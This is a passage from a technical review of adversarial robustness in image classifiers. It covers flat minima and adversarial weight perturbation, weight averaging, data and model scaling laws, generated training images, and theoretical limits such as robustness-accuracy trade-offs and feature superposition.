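To check that changes in the attack were responsible, they moved the trained weights the same distance in opposite directions and ran PGD at both points. Along a random direction, the two attacks made nearly the same changes to each picture, and robust error stayed the same. Along the most curved direction, the attacks differed much more and robust error rose sharply. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) reports that adversarial training also sharpens the loss surface of a two-class linear classifier.

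Their remedy is to raise the budget gradually. In the linear version, the budget in epoch d is

ε(d) = ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min) · d/D

clipped to between zero and the target budget, where D is the length of the warm-up. If ε_min is 0, ε_max is 16/255 and the target is 8/255, the budget reaches its target halfway through the warm-up and then stays there.

On ResNet-18, the schedule raised accuracy from 42.74% to 44.31% under the cross-entropy attack from AutoAttack, and from 43.40% to 44.55% under the DLR attack. On VGG, an older network design, these gains were under half a point, but clean accuracy rose from 71.75% to 76.44%. These figures come from the last of 200 epochs, so the schedule may have reduced robust overfitting without raising peak robust accuracy.

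A further experiment restarted the learning rate twice and combined the predictions of three saved networks. Robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 49.71% with a constant budget and 50.27% with a linear warm-up in each period. The warm-up thus added 0.56 percentage points, far less than combining the networks did.

### Measuring sharpness

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, defined sharpness as the rise in robust loss after a change ν to the weights:

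average sharpness = average over random ν of R(θ + ν) − R(θ), where ‖ν_l‖ ≤ ξ‖θ_l‖ for every layer l

Worst-case sharpness replaces the average over ν with the maximum. For the average, the researchers used ten random changes of up to half the size of each layer's weights (ξ = 0.5). For the worst case, they used gradients to search for the change that raises the loss most, and set ξ to only 0.00075 because the loss rises very quickly in the directions this search finds.

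Computing R(θ + ν) requires a new attack at the moved weights. Earlier studies failed to find a link between flatness and robustness. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the use of stored adversarial examples, which give too low an estimate of the loss once the weights have moved. Using new attacks at every point, they found that the loss surface was flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then became sharper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. By epoch 200, the network had 84% robust accuracy on training images and 43% on test images.

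Stutz and colleagues compared plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 18 variations, trying several settings for many of them. Across all the networks they trained, average sharpness had a linear correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.54 for worst-case sharpness.

The table shows some of their results. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, and the sharpness values are for the networks at the end of training.

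| Training | Average sharpness | Robust accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks wide valleys | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 38.8% | 46.0% |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| SiLU units instead of ReLU | 1.71 | 40.0% | 46.3% |
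| Extra unlabelled pictures | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

Early stopping removes most of the differences in robust accuracy between the networks. Excluding the network with extra pictures, robust accuracy at the end of training ranged from 37.2% to 46.4%. With early stopping, the best result was 47.0%, only 1.6 points above plain PGD training, and chance can shift a score on 1,000 pictures by that much. Flatness therefore seems to mainly affect how far robust accuracy falls after its peak.

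### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues built flatness into training by attacking the weights as well as the pictures. For each batch, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) works as follows:

```
δ = 10-step PGD attack on each picture x at weights θ
for each layer l:
    g = gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ_l
    v_l = γ · ‖θ_l‖ · g / ‖g‖
h = gradient of the average L(θ + v, x + δ, y) with respect to the weights
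θ = θ − η · h
```

PGD chooses a separate δ for each picture, but all pictures in the batch share one weight change, v, which raises their average loss. With γ = 0.005, v is half a percent of the size of each layer's weights. The method computes the gradient h at θ + v but applies the update to the original weights, so v never accumulates.

AWP thus lowers R(θ + v) instead of R(θ). Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.10 that rises to 0.60 when v is added to the weights, while a flat one has a loss of 0.20 that rises to 0.25. The sharp minimum is better under the plain PGD training objective, and the flat one is better under AWP's.

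One weight step per batch is enough, since tests with five or ten steps gave almost the same robustness. The default version adds about 8% to training time.

On WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised the AutoAttack score of PGD training from 52.60% to 54.04% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. With TRADES, it raised the robust score from 53.08% to 56.17%, a figure that RobustBench also lists. AWP added only 0.52 points to a method that already used extra images. All these scores come from the checkpoint that performed best on the test set, which slightly inflates the results both with and without AWP.

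AWP raises robust accuracy much more at the last checkpoint than at the best one. On PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best checkpoint and from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last, though the last-checkpoint experiment used a larger γ (0.01). On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.5 points at the best checkpoint and 9.5 at the last.

### Weight averaging and learned smoothing

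Weight averaging leaves the training steps alone. Late in training, a second copy of the network stores the average of the settings that the weights have passed through:

θ_avg ← (n · θ_avg + θ) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of weight settings already in the average. If a weight keeps jumping between 0.9 and 1.1, on opposite sides of a valley in the loss, its average is close to 1.0, which is nearer the bottom than either value. Averaging suits adversarial training, where the weights are still jumping when training ends. Predictions use only the averaged network, so they take no more computation than predictions from a single network.

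*Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined weight averaging with distillation. AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the training loss as a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss and two distillation terms. One term pulls the network's outputs towards those of an adversarially trained teacher, and the other pulls them towards those of an ordinarily trained teacher.

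Chen and colleagues report that the combination raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across five datasets and several training methods. In the previous section's comparison of soft-label methods, the same kind of combination raised the peak AutoAttack score by 2.7 points over plain PGD training.

Weight averaging appeared to help more in Pan and Yao's results, but their plain PGD model scored more than 3 points below ResNet-18s that other groups trained with plain PGD. The benefit of averaging is therefore probably closer to 2 or 3 points.

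It is also unclear whether weight averaging works by finding flatter minima. Stutz and colleagues found that the network with averaged weights was no flatter than the plain one on average, though it was slightly flatter in the worst case. The code page by Chen and colleagues describes a flatter surface in input space, which is a different property. Averaging may help because it imitates an ensemble, a group of networks that vote. It also makes other techniques more effective. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found that altering the training pictures, for example by combining parts of them, raised robust accuracy significantly when they also averaged the weights.

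### Sharpness and the scale of the weights

A ReLU network computes the same function if we multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, but this rescaling can make the network look much flatter or sharper. Suppose two layers have one weight each, both equal to 1. Adding 0.05 to the second weight changes the output by 5%. After rescaling, the second weight is 0.1, and adding 0.05 changes the output by 50%.

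Stutz and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 1,990 for their plain PGD network. It fell to 505 when they scaled the network up by a factor of two and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down by half, but robustness did not change. Across networks, this eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness.

Their own measure avoids the problem by scaling ν to the size of each layer's weights. In the example, a 5% change to the second weight changes the output by 5% both before and after rescaling. Wu and colleagues limit their weight attack the same way, for the same reason. This solves the problem only partly, because rescaling a single unit inside a layer also leaves the function unchanged but alters that unit's share of the total size of the layer's weights.

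The objection applies more strongly to the evidence that larger budgets produce sharper minima. Liu and colleagues corrected their eigenvalues for the scale of the loss but not for the scale of the weights. The penalty on large weights in a linear classifier suggests that training with larger budgets might produce smaller weights. If it does, part of the increase in curvature could come from the scale of the weights alone.

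### Whether flatness causes robustness

Confidence could plausibly explain the correlation between flatness and robustness, because it can affect both. When a network gives very confident wrong answers, its robust loss is high, and small weight changes can also change that loss a lot. Label smoothing, which makes the network less confident, nearly halved average sharpness in the table but added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy at the end of training. The correlation is also weaker for errors than for loss. Across the 19 training methods that Stutz and colleagues tabulate, average sharpness correlates with robust error at about 0.66.

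AWP is better evidence than a correlation because it changes flatness deliberately. Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for it, using a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error on new data of a classifier whose weights are randomly perturbed. The bound includes the rise in training error that these perturbations cause on average. AWP reduces the worst-case rise, which is at least as large as the average.

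However, their experiments show that a flat minimum helps only if the network is also robust on the training images. Training with random weight changes as large as the weights themselves produced a surface about as flat as AWP's, but robust test accuracy fell because the network no longer fitted the training images well. Making AWP too strong (γ = 0.02) gave the flattest surface of all and also lowered robustness. Early stopping also gave a flatter surface than several more robust methods.

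*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) repeated the test with weight attacks of different sizes. Small attacks improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it significantly. The study concludes that most of AWP's gain comes from suppressing robust overfitting.

The same improvements may have causes other than flatness. Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that a network trained with distillation used features shared between classes about as much at the end of training as at its peak, while plain PGD training discarded them. They did not measure sharpness, so the flatter surface and the shared features could both result from less certain labels. Separating the two would require changing the sharpness while keeping the features the same.

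### The gain with the data fixed

The table lists the gains from this section's methods when the training set is unchanged. All are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method and network | Attack | Without | With | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP with PGD training, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |
| AWP with TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
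| AWP with PGD training, PreActResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 52.79% | 55.39% | 2.60 |
| Weight averaging, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 45.4% | 47.0% | 1.6 |
| Distillation and weight averaging, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 47.74% | 50.42% | 2.68 |
| Gradual increase of ε, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack | 42.74% | 44.31% | 1.57 |

These comparisons use the best or early-stopped checkpoints, except for the last row, which compares networks at the end of training. So a better minimum has added roughly 1.5 to 3 points of robust accuracy beyond early stopping. Adding the gains together would overstate the total, because the methods partly fix the same decline.

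RobustBench gives a rough ceiling for such improvements. Its best entry that lists no extra training images scores 4.7 points higher in robust accuracy than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, which has the same WideResNet-34-20 design. That gap also includes the effects of every other change in the training method. The overall record is another 15.6 points higher.

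## How robust accuracy grows with data, model size and compute

Better minima and earlier stopping each add a few points of robust accuracy, but 500,000 extra images added 6.5 points in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small. Their PGD-trained network fitted nearly all attacked training images but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. They also proved that, in a simple data model, robustness needs many more examples than clean accuracy.

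### Why robustness needs more examples

The model has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers:

x = y · μ + noise

Here μ is a fixed list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise can therefore be much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, so a classifier must combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

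The weights w of a simple linear classifier are the average of its n training inputs, each multiplied by its label. These weights equal μ plus noise of about σ/√n per coordinate. On a new input, the margin averages about d, because the noise in the weights is positive in some coordinates and negative in others and mostly cancels.

An attacker can lower this margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear example earlier. That sum uses absolute values, so the leftover noise no longer cancels. As long as noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8 · d · σ/√n. The attack leaves most of the margin intact only if εσ/√n is small, so n must be at least of the order of ε²σ². With σ at its largest, this is

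n ≈ constant · ε² · √d

With d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and one training example, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is above 99.9%. The attack lowers the margin by about 10,200, which leaves robust accuracy just below 50%. With four examples, the attack lowers the margin by about 5,400, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%. If the input had 10,000 times as many dimensions and σ were 10 times as large, one example would still be enough for clean accuracy, but the same robust accuracy would require about 400.

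Schmidt and colleagues proved that a better learning algorithm could not avoid this. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than always predicting the same class. The proof covers neural networks as well as linear classifiers.

However, the result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers still need many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 does not. This is consistent with the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found inside their MNIST network.

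In experiments on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, clean accuracy levelled off with fewer training images than robust accuracy did. The theorem can't predict how many images CIFAR-10 would need, because it assumes that the data come from two Gaussian distributions, which isn't true of photographs of cats and dogs.

### Unlabelled pictures

Many of the extra examples do not need a human label. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into the ordinary error on unaltered pictures and a term that measures how often an attack changes the network's answer. Only the first requires the correct label. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they also improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

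The TRADES loss has a similar structure, and its second term needs no label, so training can apply it to any picture.

A simpler approach is pseudo-labelling, in which an ordinarily trained classifier labels the new pictures and adversarial training treats those labels as correct. Some labels will be wrong, but ordinary classifiers make few mistakes on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Carmon and colleagues used this method in 2019 with real photographs. The 6.5-point gain in Rice and colleagues' experiments also came from pseudo-labelled pictures, and it is the cleanest measure of the benefit because the network stayed the same.

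### Generated pictures

Since 2021, most of the extra pictures have come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new pictures that resemble the ones they were trained on. Researchers can generate as many of these pictures as they have time for.

The table compares three studies that used the same network design, WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights: *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021), *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) and Wang et al. (2023). The figures are for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, as compiled in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025).

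| Study | Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi et al., 2021 | 1 million | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal et al., 2021 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang et al., 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Improving the quality of the images raised robust accuracy more than adding more of them. Gowal and colleagues reached 63.58% with one million images and 400 epochs of training. Using 100 million images and training five times as long added only 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues gained another 4.6 points with 50 million images from a better diffusion model, EDM.

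Their recipe became standard. Each batch contains about 80% generated and 20% real images. Training uses TRADES with a ten-step attack, slightly softened labels, weight averaging, and early stopping on 1,024 held-out real images to choose the final network.

None of these comparisons shows what the same network would score without generated pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues ran that test on a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and learns how they relate to each other. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with different proportions of real and generated pictures and measured robust accuracy with 40-step PGD.

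| Share of generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The best mixture added 16.9 points of robust accuracy and 17.2 points of clean accuracy. Some of this gain probably comes from avoiding robust overfitting, because the network trained without generated pictures went through the same 50,000 pictures 1,000 times without early stopping. Once there were enough generated pictures, removing the real ones altogether lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

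### More data without an attack in training

If lack of data were the whole problem, ordinary training on enough correctly labelled pictures should also produce a robust network. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested this with drawings of curves, where the task was to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program drew each curve from random parameters and computed the correct label, so the researchers could produce as much data as they wanted.

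A standard 34-layer network trained on 66 million drawings, with none repeated, reached 98.75% clean accuracy, compared with 89.35% for a network trained on about 33,000 drawings. But a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which makes pixel changes that are very hard to see, reduced the first network's accuracy to 12.86%. The attack caused mistakes even on easy drawings with an obvious crossing.

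The researchers then restricted the attacker to the data manifold, the set of pictures that the drawing program can produce. The attacker could change only the curve's parameters, and the program recomputed the correct label after each change. The strongest such attack left accuracy at 94.8%, and most errors were on curves that nearly touched or barely crossed.

After training on 66 million examples, the network could classify real drawings, including slightly altered ones, but not pictures just outside that set, which were absent from its training data. When Kindermans and Staats added random noise to the training pixels, accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. The noise was about 32 times as large as the attack in ℓ2 distance, so the attacked pictures lay well inside the region the training data now covered.

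This defence is much less effective on photographs, and it weakened even on larger drawings. When the drawings were twice as high and wide, an attack with the same budget per pixel reduced the accuracy of a noise-trained network to 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats expect the amount of data needed to keep growing with the number of pixels. Extra data therefore seems to help most when training also covers the region around each picture, which adversarial training does by searching that region for the worst point.

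### Model size

More data is useful only if the network is large enough to learn from it. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness gives a theoretical reason to expect that robust networks must be large. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small, a small attack can't change its scores much.

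*Does Order Matter* summarizes the law as follows. If a function fits n noisy training labels in d dimensions, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded as n and d grow, it needs at least on the order of n × d parameters. Without the bound on the Lipschitz constant, far fewer parameters are enough to fit the labels. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The largest networks in the tables have parameter counts of the same order of magnitude, but this may be a coincidence, because the law leaves out constant factors and makes assumptions about how the data are distributed.

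The law also doesn't directly describe how a network behaves on new pictures. For 300 million generated pictures, n × d is almost a trillion, over 2,000 times the size of any network discussed here. However, the law applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level in the labels, and a network trained on each picture only once or twice probably doesn't fit the labels that closely.

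Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust test performance as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* takes up. Let v be the noise in the labels, measured as a squared error, C the Lipschitz constant and ρ the attacker's ℓ2 budget. The paper proves that

robust test loss − robust training loss ≥ v − (√(clean training loss) + Cρ)²

whenever the right-hand side is positive. If v is 0.25, the training loss is 0.01 and Cρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. A smooth function that has fitted the noise will therefore do well under attack on its training pictures and worse on new ones.

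From this gap, the paper derives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over all functions of a given smoothness, the bound is of the order n^(1/d), as in earlier work that did not consider attacks. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and 300 million pictures would raise it only to 1.006, so the bound hardly constrains an image classifier. A finer analysis, limited to functions with a small loss, gives a bound that also depends on the attacker's budget and the size of the loss. The paper thus connects the law to test performance in principle, but its results can't be used to determine how large a CIFAR-10 network should be.

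In Gowal and colleagues' study, making a WideResNet more than seven times larger, from 36 million to 267 million weights, raised robust accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, from 63.38% to 66.11%. Both models were trained on the same images for the same number of epochs.

Network design also matters. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 71.31% robust accuracy with a vision transformer of 85 million weights, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WideResNet. The transformer is a third the size and needs only a little over half as much computation per image. Training settings could explain part of the difference. The transformer used a newer optimizer, Lion, and did very badly with the usual one, though switching a WideResNet to Lion added only 0.11 points.

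Longer training then raised the robust accuracy of a transformer with 302 million weights from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000 (one of the study's tables has 74.94%), with clean accuracy of 95.76%. This is 1.3 points above the top result on the RobustBench leaderboard, 73.71%, although the leaderboard did not list the transformer in April 2026. With the standard mixture, the longer run would have used each generated picture about eight times, so the gain came from repeating pictures, which one would usually expect to cause overfitting.

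Transformers also did better on ImageNet. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit and benchmark, compares a small vision transformer with a ResNet-50 of similar size, both adversarially trained at a budget of 4/255. The transformer was 4.30 points more accurate under AutoAttack and 1.33 points more accurate on unaltered images. VGG13, a much older design, had the lowest robust accuracy, at 23.08%.

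### More computation with few pictures

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as computation, network size and amount of data. Researchers who train language models use them to decide how to allocate computation before starting a large run.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size, the training loss, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the length of training and whether it included one million generated pictures. They then took the best AutoAttack result at each level of computation and fitted

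robust accuracy = 50.86 × (computation)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise it from 60% to 61.4%. They concluded that more computation alone would not solve the problem.

The best network trained by Debenedetti and colleagues reached 60.14% robust accuracy. By their formula, reaching 73.71% would take hundreds of millions of times more computation. A few months later, Bartoldson and colleagues reached it with about 35 times the computation of Debenedetti and colleagues' longest runs on their largest network. The formula overestimated the computation needed because it was based on runs with at most one million generated images, so it reflected the return on computation when images were scarce. Debenedetti and colleagues had found much better returns with generated images than without, and they recommended further work on extra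 data.

They also failed to reproduce the 63.58% robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues had reached. Their own network scored 59.92% with the same settings, and checking the code and settings did not reveal why. Small differences in training can therefore change robust accuracy by as much as several of the field's improvements have. The study has no confidence intervals because one run of the largest network took more than 16 days on four graphics processors.

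### The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) varied network size and the number and quality of training pictures together. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated pictures. Including a few later runs to test the predictions, they trained 238 networks, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

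The pictures came from seven versions of diffusion and related models. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when the statistics match. The worst generator had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65. Each network rarely saw the same picture twice, so the results reflect the value of new pictures.

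Their main formula for the test loss, with its fitted values, is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

L is the TRADES loss, which combines performance on unaltered and attacked images, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows, and the second as D grows. The last term is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. This remaining loss is lowest, at 0.48, when the FID is zero.

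The formula's terms for size and data were fitted to runs with the best generator, and its two exponents for quality were fitted to runs with three others. It then accurately predicted the losses for two further generators but fitted runs with the worst generator poorly.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. A training run takes about 7,822 · N · D operations. The factor is so large because each picture requires about 27 forward passes' worth of work, and each weight in these networks takes part in about 290 operations per pass. For language models, the usual factor is 6. Minimizing L with the product N · D held fixed gives

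best N ∝ (computation)^0.48
best D ∝ (computation)^0.52

With 100 times the computation, one should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. This balance requires good images. A simpler analysis of the best runs at each level of computation gave exponents of 0.56 for network size and 0.43 for the number of images when the images were good. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so more of the added computation should go to enlarging the network.

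By this measure, Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few images. With the same compute, a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost one percentage point more than theirs. It was also trained on more distinct images from better generators, so the gain is not due to size alone. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any real images.

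To reach the record of 73.71%, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet with 366 million weights on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated pictures, adding one real picture for every seven generated ones. A smaller network needs less computation to run once trained. According to their formula, a network half the best size can reach the same loss if it is trained on more pictures, with only about 10% more training computation.

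### The predicted plateau

To turn losses into accuracies, the researchers fitted a straight line to their results:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

This is accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack. Putting the published values into the two formulas gives these predictions:

| Case | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Record network: 366 million weights, 500 million pictures, FID 1.65 | 0.70 | 74% |
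| Unlimited size and data, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 10³⁰ operations, FID 0 | 0.49 | 89% |
| Unlimited size and data, FID 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The often-quoted 90% plateau therefore assumes perfect generated images. With images as good as the best in the study, the limit would be about 84%.

Progress towards either limit would be slow. Starting from the record network, doubling the number of pictures would add about 0.8 points, and doubling the number of weights would add about 0.7. Doing both takes four times the computation.

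Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who scored about 90% in a small study covered in the next section, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is some 700 million times the computation of the record run, and would take 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The curve is almost flat near its plateau, so a small error in the plateau's estimated height could change the result enormously or mean that the target is unreachable.

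### What the extrapolation assumes

The largest training run used to fit the main formula took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimate for matching human accuracy relies on the same curve continuing to a compute budget four billion times as large, and on the effect of image quality continuing smoothly from an FID of 1.65 to zero, a range with no data.

The plateau partly reflects the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three formulas and describe the results as similar. For a budget of 10²⁵ operations and images with an FID of 1.76, the two with a constant term predict losses of 0.61 and 0.63. The third is a power law without a constant term, so it has no plateau. It predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the limit of 0.55 or 0.56 that the other two give for such images. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so those runs alone can't establish that a plateau exists.

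The two formulas with a plateau also disagree about where it is. The simpler one puts the lowest possible loss at 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the more complex one puts it at 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. These accuracies assume a linear relationship between loss and accuracy, which can't hold everywhere because it would give an accuracy of 126% at a loss of zero. If the line starts to flatten before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau would be lower than 90%.

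The researchers also excluded small networks trained on large sets of good pictures from the main fit, because they did worse than the formula predicts. Going by the stated conditions, this removed 12 of the 40 runs that used the best generator. Including them changed the fitted values little and raised the lowest possible loss only to 0.49.

A more important assumption is that the training method and the type of network stay the same. All the runs used WideResNets, TRADES and a ten-step attack, so the formula describes the limits of that combination rather than of CIFAR-10. Better network designs or training methods could change every constant in the formula.

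No one seems to have retested the law directly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that, across many networks, the success rate of attacks tends to fall by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. But that rate is an average over random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than an attack that follows the gradient, so the paper doesn't test the same relationship.

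Wu, Song and colleagues' larger transformer, which reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, is the closest thing to a test of whether Bartoldson and colleagues' formula applies beyond WideResNets. For a WideResNet with the same number of weights and images of the same quality, the formula predicts about 73% under PGD, a weaker attack, even if every repeated image counts as a new one. The transformer did about 2 points better with only 50 million distinct generated images. This is a single network, and its training included more real images than the record run, but it suggests that the constants fitted to WideResNets do not carry over to other designs.

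## How much robust accuracy the images and labels allow

Better training, more images and larger networks have all raised robust accuracy, but the images and labels may limit how high it can go. One proposed limit is a trade-off with clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that for some data no classifier can avoid this trade-off, even with unlimited examples.

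### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Their model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for high clean accuracy should therefore use the weak features.

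An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 moves each weak feature towards the wrong class. This shifts the mean of the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The reliable feature only moves from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't get around the problem. If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

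δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 99% allows at most 19%.

The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy must get at least four fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak features instead of the reliable one. But an attacker can take an example whose reliable feature is right and reverse its weak features, which makes it look just like one of those 5%. The classifier again follows the weak features and is now wrong at least four fifths of the time, so it classifies at most one fifth of the other 95% correctly, or 19% of all examples.

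Tsipras and colleagues found in experiments on real images that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training images were few, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full training sets. This fits their theoretical model of the data, although it doesn't show that photographs have the same structure.

### Non-robust features

Researchers call the weak features in this model non-robust because an attacker can reverse them within the budget, even though they help predict the label on unaltered inputs. A faint texture spread over many pixels of a photograph might be such a feature.

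This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on separate samples learn to use the same weak features, so a change that reverses those features fools both. On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels with little connection to the label, while a robust one ignored every pixel below some threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. (The next section describes a similar test on photographs, with a dataset built from robust features.)

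More accurate ImageNet classifiers also tend to be easier to attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) fitted a curve to 18 of them, relating accuracy to the size of the change an attack needs. On that curve, an attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy needs a change only about a third as large as an attack on one with 60% accuracy. But the networks differ in design as well as accuracy, so the curve can't show that accuracy itself makes them fragile.

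### Features in superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units can store only 20 features along perpendicular directions. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each active feature then produces a small false signal for every feature it overlaps with. The network can learn to suppress these signals as long as they stay small.

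An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose 50 features each overlap with the "wheel" feature by 0.1, and a change to the picture activates each of them at a strength of 0.2. The false signal for "wheel" is then 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as strong as the signal from a real wheel.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units and then reproduce them. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and attacks generally did more damage. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

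The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to analyse ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet at several ℓ2 budgets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. With the same number of features allowed, the autoencoders described the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128.

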